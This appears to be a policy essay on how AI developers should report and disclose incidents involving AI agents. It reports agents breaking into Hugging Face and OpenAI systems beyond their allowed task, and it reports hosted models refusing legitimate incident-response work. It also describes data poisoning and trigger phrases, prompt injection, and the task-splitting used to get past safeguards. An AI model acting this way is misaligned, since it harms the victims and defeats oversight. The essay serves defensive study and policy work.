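The protection should cover only the report, not the conduct it describes. If Alder reported that its agents had attacked a hospital, the state and the hospital could still subpoena Alder's logs and sue over the attack. Otherwise a developer could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it. US aviation has a similar rule. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations, but not for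 crimes or accidents.

Employees who report problems need protection too, because they may be the only other people who know about a near miss. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. Broader protection would make hidden incidents more likely to come out, which would give developers less reason to stay silent.

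Penalties also encourage developers to report, but California's are modest. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Adding one maximum fine to Alder's $10 million cost of being caught would lower the break-even chance only from 20% to about 18%.

Powers to investigate are probably more important than penalties, which have little effect if nobody can discover the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. All three helped expose what happened at OpenAI, but mostly after the damage was done.

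Arnold and Llerena would let agencies demand more information after a serious incident, because officials cannot know in advance everything they will need. California's experience suggests that the power to demand information is not enough, since its attorney general already had subpoenas and still complains of receiving too little information. An agency also needs technical staff or outside auditors who know which records to request. In September 2026, OpenAI backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

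*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, so the law starts by collecting evidence to guide later rules. The report also urges California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a serious problem for the current law, because its definition excludes most incidents and therefore most of the evidence legislators would need to improve it.

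## Sharing details of agent tooling and malicious data

A law can require a developer to report an attack, but the developer still decides most of what other companies and the public learn about how it worked. This decision is difficult for agent tooling (the software that lets a model act) and data vectors (the data through which an attack enters), because details that help readers recognise an attack can also show them how to carry one out.

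### Spotting an agent and building one

Suppose an AI agent broke into Alder AI, the fictional developer, and Alder later recovered the agent's files. Alder could tell other companies that the agent sent several commands a second for nine hours, repeated commands that had already worked, and stored stolen files on a public text-sharing site. Their security teams could then search their own records for the same signs. Alder could also publish the agent's prompts (its written instructions), its code, and the design that let one agent assign work to others, but those details would mostly help someone build a similar agent.

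Some details are harder to classify, such as how the agents that broke into Hugging Face scrambled much of the data they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the exposed secrets, and that reproducing the agents' key recovered four times as many. Another victim of the same agents would need an explanation of the scrambling to read its own logs. Attackers would gain little from the explanation because they already know many ways to disguise data.

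Tooling details can also concern a developer's own defences. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a weakness that the security company Check Point found in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked ordinary web connections, but data could still leave through another channel. Check Point told OpenAI privately, and OpenAI fixed the problem on 20 February 2026. There was no evidence that anyone had used the weakness in an attack. Because OpenAI runs the sandbox itself, one repair protected every user. Other developers could then look for the same gap in their own sandboxes.

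### How long an indicator stays useful

Publishing indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, is easy to justify because they teach other attackers almost nothing. However, they lose value when the intruder changes them. The agents at Hugging Face sent and received commands entirely through other people's public services, and noze counts more than a hundred single-use addresses at one of them. Elastic warns that defenders can rarely rely for long on an address from this kind of moving channel.

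Agents can also replace malicious software automatically. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its programs. When they had, the agents kept rebuilding the programs until the products no longer detected them. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now evade new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

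Suppose that Alder's intruder attacks ten companies a day. It attacks Alder on the first day it uses a certain network address, and Alder publishes the address at the end of the second day. The benefit depends on how often the intruder changes addresses:

| Intruder changes its address | Future victims that could block it | Other past victims that could find it in their records |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 50 | 19 |
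| Every night | 0 | 9 |
| For every victim | 0 | 0 |

A company can still use an address that an intruder has abandoned to find a break-in it had missed. This is especially useful against spies, who may stay in a network for months.

Descriptions of behaviour usually stay useful for longer than addresses. Hugging Face's staff noticed that the agents repeated successful actions, followed skilled moves with pointless or malformed commands, and left encryption keys behind. But some of these signs may disappear as attackers improve their agents. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that the July agents were conspicuous because nobody had told them to be stealthy. An attacker who reads a list of these mistakes can instruct an agent to avoid them.

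Elastic suggests treating such mistakes as supporting evidence and focusing on steps that an intruder can hardly avoid. For example, a program that normally only processes datasets may open a command line, or someone may collect passwords and then use them from an unfamiliar place. SANS recommends planting false passwords and systems, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. A company can discuss this tactic publicly as long as it does not reveal where its decoys are.

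### Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) started the best-known argument over how much to disclose about agent tooling. It described how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The group misused the product but did not breach Anthropic itself. Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do, but it had no general view of the victims' networks.

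Anthropic described the tooling in outline. The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators claimed to work for security firms carrying out authorised tests. Claude ran common open-source security tools through connecting programs called MCP servers, and the group's software kept track of progress between sessions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose targets and approved the riskier steps. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords that did not work.

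The report left out prompts, code and the names of the open-source tools, as well as the indicators whose absence Kevin Beaumont had criticised. In The Stack, a security specialist known as djnn argued that a threat report should mainly help others find the same attack on their networks. djnn wanted the usual material for this, such as web domains, file fingerprints and a list of techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and complained that little of the account was verifiable.

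mbgsec (2025), a security blog, went further, arguing that Anthropic had given defenders no hard technical data but had given capable hackers a blueprint for the same approach. Both complaints can be right. An outline of the tooling gives a victim's security team little to search for, yet it tells an imitator that splitting up the work succeeds and roughly how to organise it.

The outline was probably most useful to other AI developers. Anthropic mentioned sustained rates of several operations a second, and far more data going into the model than text coming out. A company that runs its own models could look for accounts with the same pattern, but a bank or chemical manufacturer under attack could not see most of this activity.

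Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with information-sharing agreements. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes him as saying they were "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Anthropic also told affected organisations and the authorities.

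Private sharing made sense for the first few weeks. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign and banning accounts, and a public notice could have warned operators whose accounts it had not yet found. The reason for keeping the details private was much weaker by 13 November, about two months after Anthropic first detected the group. By then, the group presumably knew from the bans that Anthropic had caught it, and had probably changed its addresses.

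The old indicators could still have helped people who were not Anthropic's partners. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams continuing access to victims' networks, so intruders may have remained there after Anthropic closed the group's Claude accounts. The group may also have attacked organisations without using Claude, and Anthropic would not have known to warn them. But Klein told CyberScoop that he could not reveal all the evidence linking the group to China, and publishing some indicators might have exposed that evidence.

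Other companies have published more. In October 2025, the security company Volexity released indicators in a report on another group that it thought was using AI and that had suspected links to China. The comparison is imperfect because Volexity investigates break-ins on its customers' networks, where such traces are easier to collect. SC Media took a milder view of Anthropic's omissions, noting that outside verification often takes time and that victims may need to finish their own investigations before speaking.

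Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted more specifics, including prompts, code samples, failures, "friction points" and how often people had to step in. Defenders who know where agents fail or need human help could better judge when an attack is most likely to slow down or become visible. An attacker could also use a list of failures to improve an agent, but would still have to do the work. Working prompts and code would remove much of that work, and Klein described building the software as the hardest part of the operation.

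### What Anthropic released later

In June 2026, Anthropic gave a fuller account of the campaign. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared it with the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The paper matched the group's actions to 30 techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, identified the kinds of passwords and keys the group had stolen, and explained that the operators themselves had directed the final copying of data. This answered some of the critics' questions, but almost seven months later.

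The comparison also showed that a company could list every technique used in an AI attack in a standard format and still leave out what made the attack unusual. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, but dozens of accounts with medium scores had used a comparable number of techniques. The group stood out because its software let Claude link those techniques together and decide what to try next. The catalogue had no entries for this, and Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic was discussing possible additions with MITRE.

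Anthropic continued to share the indicators from the 2025 campaign only with partners, but it gave more to the public in later cases. Its September 2026 report lists indicators for several other groups. These include network addresses, domains and messaging groups.

The same report provides the best available evidence on whether the 2025 outline helped attackers. Anthropic found that the operating model it had described in November had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals. The model would have spread this way if mbgsec's warning was right, but also if attackers had developed the method themselves or copied it from elsewhere.

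Attackers could have copied the outline from plenty of other places. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had built similar software earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Anthropic reports that several of the later attackers used public frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of the same functionality. Models also improved over the period. Withholding the outline would probably have delayed few attackers, though it might have mattered more if ready-made software had not been available.

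### The malicious dataset at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's first notice on the July 2026 intrusion described the malicious dataset in one sentence, whereas the technical timeline traced the attack from the dataset through each internal system the agents reached. The notice said that the dataset used two weaknesses to run code on Hugging Face's servers, but the timeline explained that the first weakness only let the dataset read files there, which was enough to expose passwords and part of the company's code. A security team that relied on the notice might have looked only for datasets that ran code and missed any that just read files.

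Malicious datasets were not new. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* cites research that monitored more than 176,000 datasets and 705,000 models on the platform and found nine datasets with malicious loading scripts and 91 malicious models. In July 2025, a year before the intrusion, Hugging Face had removed support for such scripts from the software its users install. Attackers therefore learned little from the fact that a dataset can be dangerous, but much more from the timeline about how to get from a dataset to a company's internal systems.

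Hugging Face justified the extra detail by saying that "the technique matters more than the incident", according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Elastic used the detail to match the later stages of the attack to 22 rules for spotting suspicious activity in cloud accounts and in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The first notice had mentioned stolen cloud credentials, but the timeline described how the agents tested and used them, which let Elastic choose specific rules.

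Most of these rules already existed, so the timeline mainly helped Elastic's customers decide which ones to switch on and what to watch together. Elastic also replayed the attack with invented data to demonstrate a tool that groups related alerts. The replay does not show that Elastic's products would have stopped the real agents, and the company acknowledges that they might miss an agent built to evade them. Elastic sells these products, so it had a commercial reason to publish the exercise.

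noze used the timeline differently, turning it into questions for administrators. For instance, it asked which accounts have unrestricted control over a company's systems, and whether a hijacked program could read the keys used to create new access passes. These questions came from ordinary configuration mistakes that had made the break-in much worse. Hugging Face could have described those mistakes without quoting the agents' commands.

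The short first notice and OpenAI's admission were enough for SANS Internet Storm Center to recommend general precautions without the timeline. It advised companies to isolate test environments for agents, limit what automated accounts can do, and prepare an AI model that would not refuse to analyse attack records. People writing or choosing detection rules benefited from more detail.

### Whether anyone copied the attack

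No publicly known attack has been traced to someone copying the Hugging Face timeline, but this is only weak evidence that publishing it was safe. By early December, the timeline had been public for just over four months. Many victims never report an attack, and those that do often cannot tell where the intruder learned a method. Hugging Face had also closed the entry routes, so an imitator would have had to adapt them to another company's software, and the result might not look like a copy.

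There is better evidence that attackers read other kinds of disclosure. Anthropic's September report describes an extortionist who appeared to study particular targets by collecting reports submitted to bug bounty programmes, which pay people for finding flaws.

Another case in that report shows how quickly someone can reuse a data-based attack. A Russian-speaking criminal planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment, which then revealed the vendor's keys for several AI services. Over roughly four days, the criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies with similar techniques, adjusting them slightly for each target. Although this attacker was reusing their own method rather than a published one, a disclosure containing the exact instructions could have given other criminals a similar starting point.

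Alder could publish its doctored recipe file with little risk once every user of the program that processed it had installed a fix. If the file instead contained hidden instructions that many models were likely to follow, there might be no complete fix. Alder could then publicly explain what kind of document carried the instructions and which permissions made the damage possible, but share the exact wording only with companies testing their defences.

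### Poisoned training data

Alder can protect the program that processed the recipe file by repairing it, but deleting poisoned training examples does not change a model that Alder has already trained on them. Other developers that trained on the same data need to know which examples to remove and whether to retrain.

It can be hard even to tell whether training was the cause. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported on a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published millions of articles a year on sites with few human readers. NewsGuard suspected that the network was writing for AI models. When it tested ten leading chatbots with false claims from the network, they repeated the claims about a third of the time.

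If a chatbot had found the articles through a web search, its developer could block the sites at once. But if the model had absorbed the claims in training, the developer might have to remove the articles from its training data and retrain it. Later that year, a study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in only 5% of answers, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. They concluded that gaps in the available information explained this better than successful manipulation of the models did.

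A list of the network's sites would be useful under either explanation, because developers could exclude the sites from both searches and training. It would give other propagandists very little they could use. Like a network address, though, the list would go out of date as the operators opened new sites.

An experiment from October 2025 suggests why developers may need such precise information. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The result may not hold for more harmful behaviour, or for today's leading models, since the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

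If Alder trained on a billion documents, 250 malicious ones would be one in four million. Alder would be unlikely to find them by inspection, but could delete them in minutes if someone supplied their fingerprints. An attacker could not learn what the documents contained from the fingerprints.

The researchers said they had published the number because they thought defenders needed to know that a small, fixed number of documents might be enough for an attack. Some defenders had assumed that an attacker must control a percentage of the training data. The researchers thought attackers would gain less, because their main difficulty was getting any documents into a developer's training data. This reasoning applies to the general finding, but disclosing exactly how an attacker had got documents into a widely used dataset would help other attackers with that difficulty.

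The trigger phrase is the most sensitive detail. Until developers retrain or withdraw the affected models, anyone who knows the phrase can set off the unwanted behaviour. But developers need it to find out whether their models are affected. Suppose 30 companies each trained a model on a poisoned dataset, only six of the models learned the behaviour, and retraining costs $2 million per model. If all 30 companies retrain as a precaution, they spend $60 million. If they receive the trigger privately and test first, they could spend $12 million plus the cost of the tests. A clean result would apply only to that trigger, so a developer might still want to remove the poisoned documents before training its next model.

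There is a precedent for helping people remove bad data without pointing others towards it. LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for training image models, withdrew one of them in 2023 after researchers at Stanford found links to child abuse images. Although this was not a deliberate attack on the dataset, users faced a similar problem. LAION released a cleaned version in 2024, so users could delete any links from their copies that were missing from the new version. Because LAION had also removed millions of other links, comparing the two versions did not reveal which ones led to illegal images.

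### Which details to release, and when

Whether a developer should publish details of agent tooling or malicious data depends on who can use them and what a fix would change. A software flaw is fixed when the companies at risk have repaired it, and a poisoned model is fixed when developers have retrained or withdrawn every affected version.

| Detail | Value to defenders | Value to attackers before a fix | Value to attackers after a fix |
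|---|---|---|---|
| Network addresses and file fingerprints | High for a short time, then useful for searching old records | Low | Low |
| Patterns of behaviour and abused services | High, and longer-lasting | Low to moderate, because attackers can adjust | Much the same |
| Outline of an attacking agent's design | Moderate, mostly for AI developers | Moderate, but lower if similar software is public | Much the same |
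| An attacking agent's prompts and code | Moderate, mostly for testing safeguards | High | Still substantial, because the code may work with another model or against other targets |
| Which program mishandled a malicious file, and how | High for others who use that program or similar ones | High | Low |
| The malicious file itself | Moderate before a fix; useful afterwards for testing the repair | Very high | Low against the repaired program |
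| Fingerprints of poisoned training examples | High for anyone who trained on them | Low | Low |
| Trigger for a poisoned model | High before a fix, for testing models | Very high | Low |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured most of the effects, but they still suggest releasing details of different parts of the same attack at different times. A developer can usually publish fingerprints once doing so will not interfere with removing the intruder. It can share a malicious file or a trigger with affected companies straight away, and with the public after those companies have dealt with it.

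A published attack agent is hard to make safe. A developer can improve its own model's safeguards so that the old prompts stop working, but an attacker can run the same code with a model that has no safeguards. Unless similar software is already public, developers have good reason to share the working code only with a small group of testers, even after the original victims have fixed their systems.

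## Naming the models involved

An attacker can run the same agent software with different models, so a description of the software leaves out much of what made an attack succeed. Naming the model fills part of that gap, but a single attack can involve three models. Suppose a criminal's agent emails hidden instructions to Alder AI's customer-support assistant, which follows them and reveals customers' records. The criminal's agent runs on one model, the assistant runs on another, and Alder's staff may use a third to read the logs afterward. Alder has to decide separately whether to name the attacking, attacked and investigating models, because each name helps different people.

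### Who can use the attacking model's name

If the attacker used a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, the provider is best placed to act on the model's name. It can look for the attacker's account in its logs, cut off access and search for other victims. The victim can tell the provider privately, so none of this requires a public announcement. If the attacker used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be no logs to search or access to cut off.

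Other defenders can use a model's name to judge how many attackers could repeat an attack. Hugging Face's early guesses were a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, and criminals could probably have repeated the attack with either. Wijk and colleagues later found that about 95% of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased model, which criminals could not obtain, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. But customers could already use Sol, albeit with more safeguards, and OpenAI reports that one Sol agent reproduced part of the attack and ran code on a Hugging Face production server, although its attempts to get wider access failed.

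Regulators can learn about models that the public has never seen. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to usually be more capable than their public ones, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. They think the gap may grow as developers use AI to speed up their own research. A government that hears only about released models would then underestimate what AI can do.

OpenAI's technical report identifies the unreleased model only as an "internal-only research model". A codename would reveal almost nothing to attackers, but it would help outsiders follow a model from one incident to the next. The report also mentions that a different internal model took part in the attacks on the company's own systems on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but had gone through different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's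 behaviour. Without codenames, a reader could easily assume that a single internal model was behind everything.

Even a developer can lose track of closely related versions. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work using the family of models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. They then found another version from the family and shut it down on 29 July.

### Whether the name helps attackers

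Attackers may read the name of a successful attacking model as a recommendation. But naming a well-known model probably adds little to what they can learn from public rankings and by trying models themselves. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested attacking agents that ran on 15 models, chosen partly from a public usage ranking and partly from reports of real attacks. It found that the most capable proprietary models were mostly unsuitable because they refused such tasks. A criminal who ran similar tests would soon learn which models would comply.

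Naming the model is riskier if it is an obscure open-weight model that is unusually capable and compliant, because the name could save other attackers a lot of testing. In that case, the victim could give the name to other defenders privately and say publicly only that the attacker used an open-weight model.

Attackers cannot use an unreleased model unless they steal it, but describing its abilities may tempt them to try. Such descriptions can also be marketing, as the SANS Internet Storm Center warned after OpenAI's announcement.

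### What a name leaves out

Customers cannot tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the July intrusion how the model will behave in ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests, and the agents lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI's products give a model. SANS Internet Storm Center therefore describes the test as measuring the most the models could do rather than their normal behaviour.

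OpenAI later ran preliminary experiments to measure the effect of these settings. Its models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's products. If agents had previously done this in 20% of runs, a hundredfold fall would leave 0.2%, or 20 in every 10,000 runs. The result covers models that misbehave without being asked to, so it does not show how well the same settings would hold back a criminal who deliberately used the model in an attack.

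Task instructions matter too. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were told they could use only one specified flaw and would fail if they did anything else. The agents therefore knew they were breaking the rules. Forlini points out that ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which companies can use as they are or change. Because OpenAI withheld its prompt, readers cannot tell whether its version put more pressure on the agents to succeed by any means. OpenAI could have resolved this by listing its changes, which would probably have given attackers little help.

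Outsiders also need to know how much computing an attack used. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens, the units of text a model writes while working through a problem, than its products allow. It found that agents with larger budgets could be more likely to join the unauthorised message board and the attack. The investigators' report, as cleared by OpenAI for publication, omits some figures about the scale of the transcripts, which OpenAI considered intellectual property. Without a rough cost, other companies cannot judge whether a similar attack would take $1,000 of computing, which many criminals could spend, or $10 million, which very few could.

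OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the internal model, again citing intellectual property. But in its own report, published the same day, OpenAI described the model as similar in scale to Sol and explained that it had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. These details give a plausible reason for the model's behaviour, but they are not enough to judge whether models with similar training would behave the same way.

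More testing might have helped, but OpenAI had blocked the investigators and, it said, its own researchers from accessing the model. This was a sensible precaution against another escape or a theft, but it also prevented anyone outside OpenAI from checking how the model behaved with different instructions or with its safeguards on. The public would have learned more from a few supervised tests than from the model's name.

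### How a victim can identify the attacking model

Attackers sometimes reveal which model they used. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which the security group Unit 42 identified the Chinese model DeepSeek from records the attacker had accidentally exposed. Most victims, however, see only what the agent does on their own systems.

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether decoy services could be used to identify the models behind attacking agents. They combined the model names that the agents gave with characteristic patterns in the agents' writing. On two of the decoys, this method picked the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of runs.

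In 32% of runs, the agent misidentified its own model at least once, usually as a retired one. Agents running on 13 of the 15 models falsely claimed at some point to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A victim that copied a name from its logs could accuse a company whose model had nothing to do with the attack.

An attacker can also tell an agent to give a false name. When the researchers did this with agents running on six models, the share of runs in which the stated name identified the right model fell from 95% to 8%. Writing patterns still identified the model in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. That experiment covered a single task and models whose writing the researchers had already collected. In the main tests, writing patterns alone identified the right model in 36 to 54% of runs.

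In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) also tried to identify models, using the behaviour of 14 models as they browsed the web for harmless purposes. Their best scores reached 96% on a standard measure of accuracy when all the models used the same agent software, but fell almost to chance when the software changed. Training the identification system on two kinds of software raised the scores to between 74 and 81%. The system was much less reliable at recognising when a model was new to it, which is a serious limitation for cases like Hugging Face's, where nobody outside OpenAI had any record of how the main attacking model behaved.

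A victim should therefore treat a name worked out this way as a lead. It can privately ask the provider to check its logs before accusing anyone in public. If it does publish the name, it should say whether the evidence is the provider's confirmation, the attacker's own files or the agent's behaviour. It need not explain exactly how it recognised the behaviour. Pasquini and colleagues warn that deception techniques lose their value as they become public, although the team has released its own code.

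### Naming the model that was attacked

If Alder names the model behind its support assistant, other companies that use the model can check their products, but attackers can also look for those companies. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the model can choose methods already known to work on it and waste less time on others.

Keeping a model's name secret may not stop a determined attacker from finding it. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite LLMmap, a system published in 2025, which used a product's answers to identify the model behind it with over 95% accuracy across 42 versions. Coaxing a product into revealing its model works less well. *Invisible Traces* (2025) found that an automated version often gave the wrong answer.

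It is harder to tell from answers alone whether a developer built one model from another. A company might need to know this if its model is a modified copy of the one in a disclosure. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that methods that can examine a model's internal workings are more reliable, because answers vary from one attempt to the next. Newer methods such as Han, Kang and colleagues' *SetPrint* (2026) have improved on earlier ones that use only answers. Alder could still save its customers a lot of work by saying which model its assistant came from.

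How much an attacker gains from knowing the model's name has received less attention. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tried to make a simulated banking assistant reveal personal data by hiding instructions in the material it read. Using the correct names of the user and the model raised the success rate by 4.1% over a baseline of 12.69%, and wrong guesses slightly lowered it. Even if the 4.1% means percentage points, the attack would succeed only about 41 more times in 1,000 attempts. Some of that gain may have come from knowing the user's name.

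These results come from older models, such as GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues tried a published attack of the same kind on agents running on five newer models, to get them to reveal which model they used. The agents recognised the attack and never named their real model in 30 runs. However, these agents were breaking into a computer at the time, and an assistant reading a customer's email might be less suspicious.

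Knowing a model's name may help attackers more when they can prepare on a copy of the model. In the image-recognition experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, attacks generally transferred better between models with matching defences. For a chatbot, the most dangerous disclosure would combine the exact version with wording that reliably makes it misbehave. Alder could therefore name the version publicly if it withheld the wording, since the name alone seems to give attackers a small advantage and many could discover it anyway.

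### When hosted models refuse to investigate

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July intrusion with leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen passwords and keys, inside the company.

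Wijk and colleagues had the same problem when investigating OpenAI. They ran into the company's cybersecurity classifiers when they began analysing the agents' transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave them access without the classifiers, and they describe this access as crucial to their work.

Refusals of legitimate security work were not new. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from student teams defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to be useful. The rate varied by task:

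| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's defences | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for the same requests fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them.

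The study used models from 2024, so its percentages may not apply to current ones. The zero for log analysis also depends heavily on what the logs contain. Hugging Face also analysed logs, but its logs were full of working attacks. A company that tests a model only with harmless examples could easily conclude that it will cooperate in an emergency.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", and argued that open models are the fastest way to equip defenders. His company distributes such models, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Willison (2026), an independent commentator, also saw the case as strong evidence that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

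Neither point is a good reason to remove the safeguards for everyone. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's classifiers, if switched on, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A better solution is to give approved investigators broader access. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. By November, Pasquini and colleagues could use Claude Opus 5 for simulated attacks because they belonged to a cybersecurity programme, so at least some approved users had broader access.

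Joining a programme during an attack may take too long, and a provider can still refuse. SANS therefore recommends testing a capable open-weight model before an emergency. The test should use real attack material, because even the open model in Campbell and colleagues' study refused 6.6% of requests.

By naming GLM-5.2, Hugging Face gave other defenders a model to try that had already handled the records of a large attack. Attackers learned that it would process attack commands, but they could have found that out by downloading and testing it. An attacker who knows which model will read the logs might also hide instructions in them for that model. A company can reduce this risk by naming the model only after it has removed the intruder, as Hugging Face did.

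Hugging Face did not name the hosted models that had refused, and gave its feedback to their providers privately. Publishing the names would have helped other companies plan and pressured the providers to offer investigators a way around the refusals. It might also have shown attackers which models' safeguards they could trigger on purpose by leaving text in the logs that provokes a refusal. That tactic would pose little risk to companies with a tested model of their own.

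## Whom to tell, and how soon

It makes sense for a developer to tell people in roughly the order of how quickly they can act. A customer can cancel a stolen key in minutes, a software maker may need days to repair a flaw, and a legislature can take a year to change a law. Many recipients need only one or two details, so the developer can often warn them long before it understands the whole attack.

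### Affected customers and their own users

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 other companies. On 6 October 2026, it found an intruder using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the company published a first bulletin three days later. According to the summary of the bulletin in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached keys and tokens that a limited number of customers had stored with Fireworks. The company had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or live traffic.

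On 9 November, Fireworks announced that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for some customers, datasets and unfinished model weights. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that there had been a second intrusion on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks had detected it the same day. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said tens of thousands of files were involved, some of them containing customer data.

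Three of Fireworks' customers then had to warn people of their own:

| Company | When Fireworks told it | When it told its own users |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | 9 October | Notices dated 10 November |
| Cursor, which makes a programming tool | Not public; Cursor credits its own monitoring with finding the activity | 29 to 30 October |
| Notion, which makes workplace software | 2 November, then more on 6 and 8 November | 9 November |

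Notion notified customers quickly once it knew whom to tell. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the data Fireworks first identified turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion still disconnected its systems from Fireworks the next morning. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data, and two days later it confirmed which data were affected. Notion found transcripts of customers' AI chats among them and contacted the affected customers the following day. If the intruders got the chats on 24 October, Notion notified customers 16 days later, but it had known which data were affected for only the last of those days.

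OpenAI has also had to wait for a supplier. In November 2025, someone stole data about OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on its website. Mixpanel discovered the theft on 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI told users the next day, in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). Three weeks later, it corrected the public post, which had mentioned users of its programming interface but left out some ChatGPT users. OpenAI said it had sent direct notices to everyone affected at the same time, so the mistake probably mattered little to them, but someone who relied on the public post could have wrongly concluded they were safe.

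Affected people mostly need to know which of their data or passwords the intruder accessed, and what to do. Notion let affected customers retrieve the exposed transcripts inside their own workspaces and advised them to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat. This is more useful than a general warning because few people remember everything they have typed into a chatbot, and it gives other attackers no useful information.

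Customers need to hear about stolen keys sooner than about stolen chats. Fireworks linked the early October attack to criminals who resell access to AI models. Greig cites researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant who have seen this kind of theft lead to more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. A supplier should therefore immediately tell customers which keys to cancel, even if it needs weeks to work out what else the intruder took.

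The customer may be the only one who can see what a stolen key gave access to. Uber's data was in cloud storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks, and Cursor's was in storage that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. Fireworks could have described its own systems honestly in its early statement about customer datasets and still have missed both sets of data.

Contracts can also mislead customers about what they need to check. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) reports that Fireworks had promised Notion not to keep its data, but Notion discovered during the investigation that Fireworks had kept data. Fireworks maintains that its service for running models keeps no data by default and that there is no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. The two statements may concern different parts of the service, since Notion also used Fireworks to classify chats.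 A customer that relied on the promise would have thought Fireworks held none of its data for attackers to steal.

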